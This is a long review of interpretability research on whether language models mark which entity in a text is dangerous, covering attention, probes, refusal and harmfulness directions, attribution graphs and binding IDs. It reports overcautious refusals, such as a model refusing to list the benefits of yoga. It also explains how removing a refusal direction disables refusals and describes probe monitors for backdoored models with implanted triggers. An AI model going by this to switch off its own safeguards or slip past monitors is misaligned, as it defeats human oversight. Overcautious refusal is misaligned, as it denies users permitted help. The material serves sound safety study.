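# Do language models keep track of which thing in a long text is dangerous?

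## What it would mean for a model to mark something as dangerous

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes long lists of numbers for every word so far, which researchers can inspect and alter. Some researchers look for information about danger in these numbers. Much of that work is about whether a request as a whole is harmful. A narrower question is whether the numbers also record *which* of several things in a text is harmful, and whether that information is still available pages later, when the text refers to the thing without naming it.

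Suppose a text begins by saying that a blue jar holds rat poison and a green jar holds sugar. Pages of recipes and other text follow, and then the user asks whether what is in the first jar can go in a cake. The answer is no, but the question contains neither "blue" nor "poison". Linguists call the jars *entities* and each stretch of words that refers to one a *mention*. "The first jar" is an *indirect reference*, a mention that does not repeat the entity's name. Its *referent*, the thing it refers to, is the blue jar. The relation between two mentions of the same entity is *coreference*. To answer correctly for the right reason, the model has to carry something it computed from the opening lines to the end of the text and connect it to the correct jar. This report calls that a *harm mark*, meaning information in the model's internal numbers that one particular entity, and not another, is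 dangerous.

### Tokens, layers and attention

The model cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of hundreds or (in large models) tens of thousands of numbers, and passes through a stack of *layers*. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result:

vector after the layer = vector before it + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

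The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum, called the *residual stream*, as a communication channel. Layers write to it, later layers read from it, and what one layer adds stays there unless another removes it. The vector at one token and one layer is an *activation*.

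Attention moves information from token to token. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. A token's key therefore affects how much weight it gets from later tokens, and its value determines what information it passes on to them. In a toy case in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the context is the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please", and the last position ends up with a weighted average of vectors for all three. It is fair to call this "reading", as long as one remembers that it is a weighted sum. For any information about rat poison to reach "the first jar", some head has to put weight on the opening lines, or on a token in between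 that already carries that information.

### Why early activations never change

A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later text cannot change it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a mask adds minus infinity to the match score of every later token before the scores become weights, which gives those tokens a weight of zero. Engineers rely on this when they build systems that compute the keys and values of past tokens once, cache them, and reuse them for every new token.

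If the activations at "rat poison" contain the information that the blue jar is dangerous, they contain exactly the same information ten pages later. Whether later tokens read that information, and how much of it reaches them, can vary, so asking whether the model "still remembers" the poison is slightly the wrong question. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured this with harmless material. They gave twelve models of up to three billion parameters a single pairing of an entity with a task and then asked for the task, with or without 256 tokens of unrelated filler in between. The filler reduced recall by a median of 0.137, and by 0.538 in one small model, Pythia-410M. Since the filler came after the pairing, it cannot have changed the activations there, so the loss must have happened between those activations and the answer.

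Because a model processes text in order, its activations at one word cannot reflect anything that comes later. In "The blue jar holds rat poison", the model has not reached "poison" when it processes "jar", so "jar" cannot carry a harm mark. The earliest word that can is "poison". In "Rat poison fills the blue jar", the word "jar" can carry the mark. If a text introduces the jar on page one and reveals its contents on page three, the disclosure cannot change the activations for the first two pages. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that the earlier token can still contain an address, which a later token then pairs with the new fact. Finding no trace of danger at the first mention therefore does not show that the mention plays no part in the answer.

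In *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat this restriction as a defect. Their example is "the old man the boat", where "man" can't be recognized as a verb until the rest of the sentence arrives. In their variant, half of each earlier token's keys keep updating as later text comes in, but its values stay fixed. A late disclosure about the blue jar could therefore change how easily later tokens find the jar's first mention, but not what information they get from it. A cruder remedy, which Song and colleagues mention from earlier work, is to feed in the text twice, so that every mention of the blue jar in the second copy comes after the poison has been disclosed.

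### Looking inside: directions, probes and patching

Suppose the model says yes to the cake. The wrong answer alone does not show which step failed. Ravulapalli and Chadha make the point with a little algebra. Let *s* be the probability that the model retains a fact, *a* the probability that it gets at the fact once retained, and *b* the chance of a lucky guess. Then

recall = b + (1 − b) × s × a

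With b at 0.04, a recall of 0.52 is equally consistent with a model that always retains the fact but retrieves it half the time and one that retains the fact half the time and always retrieves it when retained. Behaviour alone can't distinguish the two, so researchers examine the model's internals.

Most of this work assumes that a model represents a concept as a *direction*, a line in the space of activations along which the concept grows stronger or weaker. The dot product of an activation with the direction measures how much of the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation should shift the model's behaviour correspondingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. For example, some models represent the days of the week in a circle. *A Survey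 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), says that a claim about a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset.

The choice of definition can greatly affect what researchers find in a model. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers used a linear method to read off whether a square held a black or a white piece, it was right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The same could easily be true of danger. "Unfit to eat" might describe what the model represents about the blue jar much better than "dangerous" does, in which case failing to find "dangerous" would be little evidence that the model doesn't represent "unfit to eat".

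The tool in the Othello case was a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. For the jars, the property might be "this entity is dangerous" and the activation might be the one at a later "it". High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activation, but not that the model's remaining layers use it. Barez and colleagues add that a complicated enough probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it. This is a problem for harm marks because such a probe could work out "dangerous" from any activation that encodes "rat poison", whether or not the model ever does. Researchers therefore prefer simple linear probes, along with a control in which they assign the labels at random and check that the probe does much worse.

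To find out whether the model uses some piece of information, researchers turn to *activation patching*: they replace an activation in one run with that from another run and see what changes in the output. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked with short texts that place one person, Alice, in the capital of France and another, Bob, in that of Thailand. They ran the model LLaMA-30B on one such text and then on another with different people and countries. Next they lifted the activations at a country in the second text, put them in place of those at "France" in the first, and held the rest of the context's activations fixed. Asked where Alice lived, the model now favoured the capital of the transplanted country. Its answer about Bob stayed the same. A score *M*, for instance the model's preference for one answer over another, turns this into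 a number:

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

To apply the same operation to the kitchen text, we would replace the activations at one chosen position with those from a version where the blue jar holds flour, then check whether the advice about the cake changes. If it does, that position matters. If it doesn't, the position could still matter, because the model may hold the same information in several places and use the others.

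### Four possibilities

In the simplest arrangement, a *stored mark*, the model keeps the information that the blue jar is dangerous at the jar's first mention, where word order permits, or at the words that state the danger. Later mentions carry no copy, so the model has to attend back to that position when it reaches the question about the cake. Feng and Steinhardt's result fits this arrangement for a neutral property, since changing the activations at the country's token was enough to change the answer. The result extends to poison only by analogy.

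Alternatively, each later mention might pick up a *copied mark*. If page four says "she moved it to the top shelf", the activation at "it" would then already encode that the object is dangerous, before anyone has asked about a cake. Models do have connections that could carry such a copy. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) found attention heads through which a later mention attends to an earlier one, such as "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary". Their experiments did not test whether danger, as opposed to gender or number, is carried along that route.

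Alternatively, the model may do a *late lookup*. It would wait until it is settling the answer, rather than "it", to work out which jar came first, fetch the contents, and bring in the fact that such contents do not belong in a cake. The early tokens would need to hold only the plain facts (blue jar, rat poison). Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found something close to this in texts that put objects in places, move them and take them away. The models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the query was clear, instead of keeping a running account of where things were. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports much the same for boxes whose contents the text swaps. The model applied the swap at readout and did not store an updated state. Both papers again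 tested neutral facts, and a model could conceivably treat danger differently, because danger bears on so many possible questions.

The last candidate, a *context-wide signal*, barely counts as a harm mark because it responds to danger somewhere in the text without being tied to any entity. It would be as strong at "the green jar" as at "the blue jar". Tang and colleagues found a similar signal, unrelated to danger, in how their models handled the removal of an object. They call it a global suppression tag. Because the tag is global, they predicted several kinds of error, which they then confirmed in the models' behaviour.

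A model could combine these, for example by keeping a context-wide signal from the first page on and also doing a late lookup when the question comes. Telling them apart requires pairs of texts that contain the same words and differ only in which jar has the poison.

### Where the danger comes from

Rat poison is dangerous in every text, and a model learns this in training and stores it in its weights. The fact that the poison is in the blue jar comes only from the text being read. Feng and Steinhardt point out that a model's weights cannot hold an association that a text has just introduced, so the activations must hold it. Even the plain version of the example therefore combines a fact from training with a fact from the text.

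Sometimes a thing is dangerous only because of what the text says about it. Suppose it says that the shop has recalled the sugar in the green jar because it made people ill. Nothing in training teaches a model that sugar is a hazard, so if the model marks the green jar as dangerous, it must be relying on that one sentence. This makes for a cleaner experiment, because a probe cannot succeed merely by recognising words that tend to appear near warnings.

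Danger can also come from a combination of facts or from an intended use. A text might say that the green jar contains ground peanuts and later, on page five, that someone on the guest list has a peanut allergy. Neither passage is alarming by itself. Similarly, rat poison behind the skirting board is in normal use, but it becomes a threat when someone plans to put it in a cake. The one-way order of reading matters most in cases like these. The model processes the peanuts before it reads about the guest, so it can't store a mark for this danger at the jar, and only tokens from the allergy onwards can combine the two facts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models and found that they refuse a harmful aim far less reliably when they must infer it from a long text than when the text states it.

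### Missed dangers and needless refusals

If the information stays at the opening lines and "the first jar" fails to fetch it, the user gets a friendly yes to rat poison. A context-wide signal leads to the opposite mistake, in which the user asks about the second jar and the model balks at sugar. It can also flatter a model under a careless test. Such a model would correctly say no to the first jar, and a tester who stopped there would never learn that it says no to the second jar as well. (Representing something as harmful and declining to help with it are separate matters too, so the answer alone is an imperfect guide in either direction.)

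The same distinctions determine what a monitor built on probes could do. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues made in 2024 for models with a deliberately implanted bad behaviour, set off by a trigger such as the year "2024" in the prompt. The researchers took the average activation for the answer "yes" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted the average for "no", and used the difference as a direction. Measured along it, the activation at the final token separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99 per cent on a scale where guessing gets 50. But this method gives a single number for the entire input, so a comparable detector for hazards in a text could flag the kitchen as dangerous without identifying which jar held the poison. To identify the jar, a monitor would have to read the activations at individual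 mentions, which works only if the model has copied the mark there. Under a late lookup, the monitor would find no mark at "it" on page four, and could first detect the poison when the model was already settling its answer about the cake.

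## How models represent harmfulness, and at which words

MacDiarmid and colleagues built their monitor by subtracting one average from another, and much of the research on harmful requests starts in the same way. Researchers collect a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, a *prompt* being everything the model receives before it answers. They run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer and one position, and compute

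r = average activation over harmful prompts − average activation over harmless prompts

The result is a *difference-in-means* direction. Whatever the two sets share cancels out, and whatever differs on average stays in, including things nobody meant to measure. If the harmful prompts happen to be longer, or to mention knives more often, r partly measures length or knives. (Probes that learn trigger words have the same problem.)

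### Adding and removing a direction

Given r, researchers can do two things to an activation x. They can add the direction, with a number α that sets how hard they push:

x′ = x + αr

Or they can remove it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length one. The subtraction removes the part of x along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Imagine a model with only two numbers per activation, a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1). Then r is (2, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Adding r to a harmless prompt's activation of (1, 4) gives (3, 4), which matches the harmful average in its first number and keeps its own second number. Removing the direction from (3, 4) gives (0, 4). Removal sets the first number to 0 for every prompt, so that number no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It doesn't quite turn a harmful prompt into a harmless one, because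 the harmless average for that number is 1.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied both operations to 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In such models, a *chat template* surrounds the user's words with fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate r at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then chose the best one using 32 more instructions of each kind. Removing that direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing 100 other harmful instructions, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

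That answer is a little odd if the direction represents only refusal. Perhaps it represents harmfulness, and adding it made the model treat yoga as dangerous. Or perhaps it represents refusal, and the model, once it had begun to refuse, gave the kind of reason that usually comes with refusals. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the models normally refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones. Harmfulness and refusal were therefore correlated in the data, and r contains some of both.

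### Harmful but answered, harmless but refused

Models sometimes answer harmful instructions and refuse harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They collected examples of both mistakes from chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, along with harmful instructions that the models refused and harmless ones that they answered. An overcautious model might, for example, refuse a question about killing weeds because it contains the word "kill".

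The researchers read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few template tokens later, directly before the answer. Neither token comes before the end of the instruction, so attention can bring information from all of it to either one. At each token, the researchers located the cluster of harmful instructions the model refused and the cluster of harmless ones it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, meaning the harmful instructions it answered and the harmless ones it refused.

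| Instruction | At the last token of the instruction, closer to | At the last token of the whole prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | refused harmful instructions | answered harmless instructions |
| Harmless, but refused | answered harmless instructions | refused harmful instructions |

At the end of the instruction, activations group by whether the instruction is harmful, regardless of how the model responds, but a few tokens later they group by how it will respond.

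To find out how special the first position is, Zhao and colleagues compared it with its neighbours. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and scored each activation x as

s = similarity of x to the refused harmful cluster − similarity of x to the answered harmless cluster

A position that tracks harmfulness should give a high score to harmful instructions even though the model answered them, and a low score to harmless ones even though it refused them. The researchers tested all the template tokens after the instruction and the last few tokens of the instruction. Only the instruction's very last token passed both tests in all three models. This result is surprisingly local, because the representation at the token just before it is usually based on almost the same text.

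The failure of the neighbouring positions is only weak evidence against harm marks on individual words. The second-to-last token of an instruction may be "the" in one prompt and "oven" in the next. If models marked the names of dangerous things wherever they appeared in the prompt, averaging over tokens at a fixed distance from the end would obscure those marks.

The researchers also raise a second explanation for the right-hand column of the table. Activations at the end of the prompt might still group by harmfulness, with the harmful instructions that the model answers grouped among the harmless ones because the model misjudges them at that position. The researchers needed an intervention to rule this out.

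### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from those at the end of the prompt. They found that the two directions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction to a harmless instruction makes the model refuse it, so counting refusals can't show that the two directions do different things.

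The researchers therefore designed a task in which an instruction, such as one to make a cake, is followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. This reverses the pattern of ordinary conversation, where a harmful request leads to words of refusal and a harmless one to words of agreement.

Without intervention, the model replies "No" about the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". For a harmful instruction, the model normally replies "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes this to "No". Adding the refusal direction also changes it to "No", so the model wrongly denies that a harmful request could do harm.

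The harmfulness direction makes the model treat the request as more harmful, both here, where it produces "Certainly", and with ordinary prompts, where it produces refusals. It therefore can't be just a push towards negative words or towards agreeable ones. The refusal direction looks much shallower, since it favours "No" whether or not "No" is true.

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected to the word "refusal", arguing that "No" is a perfectly helpful answer to a question about harm, whereas a model that really refused would decline to answer. On this view, the refusal direction produced no real refusals in the task, which casts doubt on its name. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction usually does. In their view, it triggers words that mean refusal, and the effect of those words depends on the context. They thought that if the model did not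 have to answer "Certainly" or "No", it might sometimes decline outright and sometimes still say something like "No". The objection is a good one against the refusal direction, but it does little to weaken the case for the harmfulness direction, because "Certainly, this could cause harm" is a statement about harm however one defines refusal.

Zhao and colleagues turned the signal at the end of the instruction into a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by the cluster it falls into. Of the prompts that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply with harmful requests, it classified 75 per cent correctly, against 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. Retraining the models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the signal.

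### Harmful requests and dangerous things

Reply inversion makes this the best-tested harmfulness signal in language models, but the signal applies to a whole request, and the researchers read it at the request's end. They derived it only by comparing different prompts, whereas a harm mark requires comparing two things in the same prompt.

A high value on the harmfulness direction at the last word of "Can what is in the first jar go in a cake?" could come from a late lookup, a copied mark or a context-wide signal. To tell these apart, a researcher would also need to measure the direction at the mentions of each jar.

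Zhao and colleagues' direction may also represent whether a request is harmful rather than whether an object is dangerous. The harmful prompts in this research are mostly requests for help with wrongdoing, and the question in the reply inversion task is whether the user's prompt could cause harm. Someone who innocently asks about the jar is not seeking help with wrongdoing, so a good model should warn them by saying no and explaining why, rather than refuse to help. The model could represent the contents as deadly and the request as well meant, and then a low value on the direction would be correct. A low value at "the first jar" would therefore not show that the model had lost track of the poison.

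### Across layers and across words

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) track how a harmfulness signal builds up inside a model from layer to layer at the last token. They don't track it from word to word, which is how a harm mark would have to travel.

Their detector, HERALD, learns a separate direction v for every layer with a refinement of the difference in means:

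v ∝ S⁻¹ (average over harmful prompts − average over harmless prompts)

S measures how much the activations vary among prompts of the same kind, so multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences that are large even within one kind. HERALD then takes the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and v at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the similarity for harmful prompts stays near zero for about the first eight layers, rises steadily through the middle ones, and ends at roughly 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it stays flat or fluctuates around zero. A small classifier receives seven numbers that summarise how the similarity changes across layers, such as the layer at which it first passes a threshold and the share of steps on which it rises.

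This gave an average F1 of 89.3 over eight benchmarks with the model OLMo2-7B. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, here out of 100.) The final layer's value alone gave 87.8, so the shape of the curve adds a little. Some of the rise may come from how it is measured. Each layer has its own direction, and if the later directions separate the two kinds of prompt more cleanly, the curve will rise even if no single quantity inside the model is growing.

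Mohammad and Bayazıt found especially steady curves for prompts that disguise a harmful aim. They say this is because such prompts reveal the aim gradually, but that explanation seems to confuse the order of the words with the order of the layers. A prompt does reveal its aim word by word, but the last token comes after all the words, and attention can reach every one of them from the first layer on. A rise across layers at that token reflects how the model processes a complete prompt in stages and doesn't show which words the danger came from.

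One comparison across positions tested HERALD on the benchmark WildGuardMix with Llama-3.1-8B. HERALD scored 86.3 when it read the last token, 84.1 when it averaged over all tokens, and 80.6 when it read only the first. The first-token score is a reason to be cautious about the other two. The first token cannot reflect later text, so that score can only come from how prompts begin or from some flaw in the set-up. A random direction at the last token still scored 77.2, so a detector can evidently do quite well on this benchmark without representing harm at all.

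Mohammad and Bayazıt also added harmless text after prompts that disguised a harmful aim and read the new last token. The score fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens and to 81.5 with 200. If these scores reflect harmfulness, a harmless token well after the dangerous part of a text still carries information that something earlier was harmful, as we would expect from a context-wide signal. But 81.5 is barely above what HERALD got from first tokens, so it is hard to say how much of the signal remained after 200 tokens.

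### Kinds of harm, kinds of refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness, described so far as one direction, may have different directions for different categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike across categories. HERALD's curves also differ by category. Disguised harmful requests cross the threshold at around layer 7 and rise on 83 per cent of steps, while social stereotypes cross it only at around layer 19 and rise on 58 per cent. HERALD also did worse on benchmarks with much implicit or context-dependent harm, trailing the best dedicated safety classifier by 4.3 points on one and 8.4 on another. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that a direction separating openly harmful text from harmless text aligns poorly with such cases.

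This matters for the jars because they involve several kinds of danger. Rat poison in a cake resembles the poisonings in collections of harmful prompts, unlike ground peanuts served to a guest with an allergy or sugar that a shop has recalled. A direction learned from requests about crime could detect the poison but not the peanuts or the sugar, even if the model represents all three dangers in some other way.

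Refusal also has more structure than a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 refusal directions from different kinds of prompts that a model should refuse or wrongly refuses. Some prompts asked for harmful content. Others were too incomplete to answer, asked for something the model cannot do, or treated it as a human with a body. In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to the rest, which may be why Zhao and colleagues, who compared categories of harm, found refusal directions fairly consistent.

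The 11 directions had almost the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to the model's activations. At the strengths they report for Gemma, every direction made it refuse at least 92 per cent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93 per cent of the benign ones. The wording of the refusals varied. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one from humanising requests made the model stress that it is not a person. Removing directions revealed clearer differences between them. Without the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of prompts in categories unrelated to safety.

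To see what the directions share, Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called *features*, correspond to a recognisable concept. A small core of features appeared across the kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one or a few kinds. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) also identified several directions that drive refusal independently of one another.

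Joad and colleagues took their features from the token just before the response, where the model determines how to respond. They note that features closer to the input, such as those Zhao and colleagues studied at the end of the instruction, may look different. So we can learn little from the geometry of refusal about what a model records when it first reads something dangerous.

### From dangerous concepts to harmful requests

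*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is more helpful for seeing what happens earlier. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million features, so that they could trace which features raised or lowered which others on the way to a particular output token for a given prompt. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. They tested such graphs by suppressing groups of features in the real model and watching what changed.

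Their ordinary refusal case is a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the combination, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas. The request doesn't mention the gas, so the model has to supply that fact itself. It can do so only after reading about both chemicals, as with the peanuts and the allergy.

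Claude usually opens a refusal with "I apologize", so the researchers traced backwards from the "I". To find a more general pattern, they then examined connections between features that hold across prompts, along with the attribution graphs of 200 varied harmful requests. Two groups of features stood out. One group responds to particular dangerous concepts, mostly in ordinary text like that used in the first stage of training. These features feed a second group, which responds to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation where a human is asking an assistant for something. The second group feeds the features for refusing.

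In another of their cases, a user bluntly asked how to make a weapon. The weapon's name alone activated features for weapons. These combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a weapon, which led to features for dangerous weapon requests and then to features for harmful requests and refusals. The more general features therefore depended on the rest of the request as well as the weapon's name.

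Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn about many separate harms in the first stage of training, and that later training connects these to a general notion of a harmful request. As evidence, they found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on first-stage data. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a similar arrangement in a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2b-it. Strengthening a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse a prompt it would normally have answered, about a laboratory experiment, and the refusal was about infectious disease.

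These results suggest looking for two different features in the kitchen text. A feature for poison might well be active at the words "rat poison", regardless of what anyone asks later. A feature for harmful requests should not be active there, because nobody has made a request yet. The poison feature is a much more likely basis for a harm mark, though by itself it does not link the poison to the blue jar.

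Attribution graphs are weakest here because they take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a later token attends to one jar rather than the other. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes.

Lindsey and colleagues disagree with Zhao and colleagues on one point, suggesting that the directions earlier researchers labelled "refusal" may instead be general representations of harm. The yoga answer fits that reading, but the reply inversion results are evidence against it, at least for a direction taken from the end of the prompt. The studies also used different models. Lindsey and colleagues say Claude 3.5 Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the models in earlier studies, which may explain why they had to intervene earlier in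 the computation to stop it refusing.

### Harm features on one answer option

A short preliminary report, also from Anthropic, comes closest of any of this work to finding a mark on one thing among several. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 129 factual questions with two options each. The model got every question right when asked plainly. When the researchers added a sentence before the question saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, slightly below chance.

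The model still retained the facts. A feature that normally marks correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases. But the harmful sentence disrupted attention. Certain attention heads usually pick out the correct option because its keys match the query at the point where the model has to answer. With the harmful sentence in place, features for harmful content contributed to the keys and a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" contributed to the query, which together lowered the match score. The correct option then received less attention, often less than the wrong one. Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent.

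In another experiment, the researchers left that feature alone and strengthened a harm feature on the words of the *wrong* option, to make it look like the more harmful of the two. Accuracy rose to 81 per cent. Changing harm information at one option's words moved the model's choice to the other option, which is hard to explain with a purely context-wide signal and looks much more like a stored mark. However, the prompts were short, and both options were close to the point where the model answered. The researchers also added the extra harm information themselves, so the result shows that the model can use such information when it is present, but not that it normally distinguishes dangerous things from safe ones this way.

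The reverse intervention, weakening the harm feature on the correct option, did not reliably restore the right answer. Goel and colleagues suspect that information about harm is spread over many layers and several features, so weakening one feature leaves enough of that information to affect the answer.

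## How a property becomes attached to an entity

If a feature for poison is active at the words "rat poison", the model still has to link the poison to the blue jar and not the green one. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of linking separately from the recall of facts learned in training, and with harmless examples such as athletes, capital cities and boxes of coffee.

### Facts that come with a name

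When a model continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it gets the fact from its weights. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how this happens in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They took the activation at the last token of a name, because only that token can attend to all the others in the name. They then converted the activation into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, using the step that normally turns the final layer's activation into a prediction. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top-ranked tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

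To measure this, they counted how many of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common words. The share grew through the layers and reached nearly 50 per cent. The average of the name's initial token vectors scored only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, so the model adds most of these associations as it processes the name. The researchers switched off either the MLPs or attention for ten layers at a time and found that the early MLPs add the most.

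Attention then carries the relevant information from the name to the final token of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that recall also happens early, at the tokens of the name, in a wider set of language models.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how early a model has processed a name enough to recall a fact about it. They copied the name's activation at one layer into all the layers above it, so that those layers could add nothing, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.61 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, although some facts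 took until layer 15 or even 20. Most facts needed processing by several layers, which did not have to be adjacent. For over 80 per cent of facts, the researchers also found a second set of layers, usually deeper, that was also sufficient. They don't know whether models use these alternatives without intervention.

A single neuron can sometimes give access to much of the information a model has stored about an entity. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across many prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B they found candidates for 200 popular entities, 99 per cent of them in the first six layers. For 131 of the 200, reversing the neuron's activation reduced the model's recall of facts about that entity in particular. Reversing the Barack Obama neuron lowered recall of facts about Obama from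 1.0 to 0.123 on their scale, while recall of facts about Donald Trump was almost unchanged at 0.996. Misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages mostly activated the same neuron as the usual name. The effects were weaker in the six other models.

But the last token does not contain everything. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tried to make models reproduce a full name from the activation at its last token alone. The best models did this for up to 65 per cent of names. Phi-2 reproduced only 9 per cent of random three-token sequences, so models seem to process names differently from random sequences. When Phi-2 could also attend to the original text, it reproduced 93 per cent of the names. Common names were easier to reproduce than rare ones, and a name's frequency mattered more than its length.

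### What this predicts for rat poison

None of these experiments used a poison, but they suggest that in roughly the first quarter of the layers, the activation at "poison" should come to encode the model's associations with rat poison, such as toxicity, rodents and bait. This should happen whether or not the text mentions danger, and before anyone asks about a cake. Antifreeze would be a better test, because the name "rat poison" already reveals the danger. If the text used an obscure trade name for rat poison, these associations should be encoded less strongly, since the name appears less often in the training data.

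Toxicity might also affect answers to unrelated questions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined which words a model ranks highest after the prompt "Tom Brady plays the sport of". "Football" came first, but "quarterback" came fifth, although it isn't a sport. The paper attributes this to some attention heads extracting facts about the subject even when the prompt does not call for them. If the same is true of poisons, a question about the colour of the packet could bring up toxicity too.

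Training gives the model no such associations for the recalled sugar. Even for the rat poison, these associations are all at the word "poison" and don't indicate which jar the poison is in.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt transplanted a country's activations from one text into another and found that the model attached the new country to Alice, while Bob's country stayed the same. They propose that the model marks Alice and her country with a shared label, which they call a *binding ID*. The transplanted country had the same position in its original text as Alice's country had in the new one, so it already carried the right label.

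They call the property that a text gives an entity an *attribute*. In the example, the people are the entities and the countries are the attributes. The model gives label 0 to the first pair, Alice and France, and label 1 to the second, Bob and Thailand. It stores each label together with what it labels:

activation at an entity = vector for the entity + entity label *k*

activation at an attribute = vector for the attribute + attribute label *k*

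The two labels numbered *k* are different vectors, but the model matches them to each other. When asked which city Bob lives in, it retrieves the attribute whose label matches Bob's, Thailand, and answers "Bangkok". The model can do this without storing anything about Thailand at "Bob".

If this is right, the activations should be *factorizable*, meaning that researchers can replace one part of a pair without disturbing the rest. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for Alice, France or both with those for their counterparts from another text. When they replaced both, the model gave the new person the new country. When asked about Alice, whose activations were gone, it rated all the countries about equally likely. They also had to replace the activations at the token after each person's name, because that token carried the label too. A search for a label at "jar" should therefore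 include the next word.

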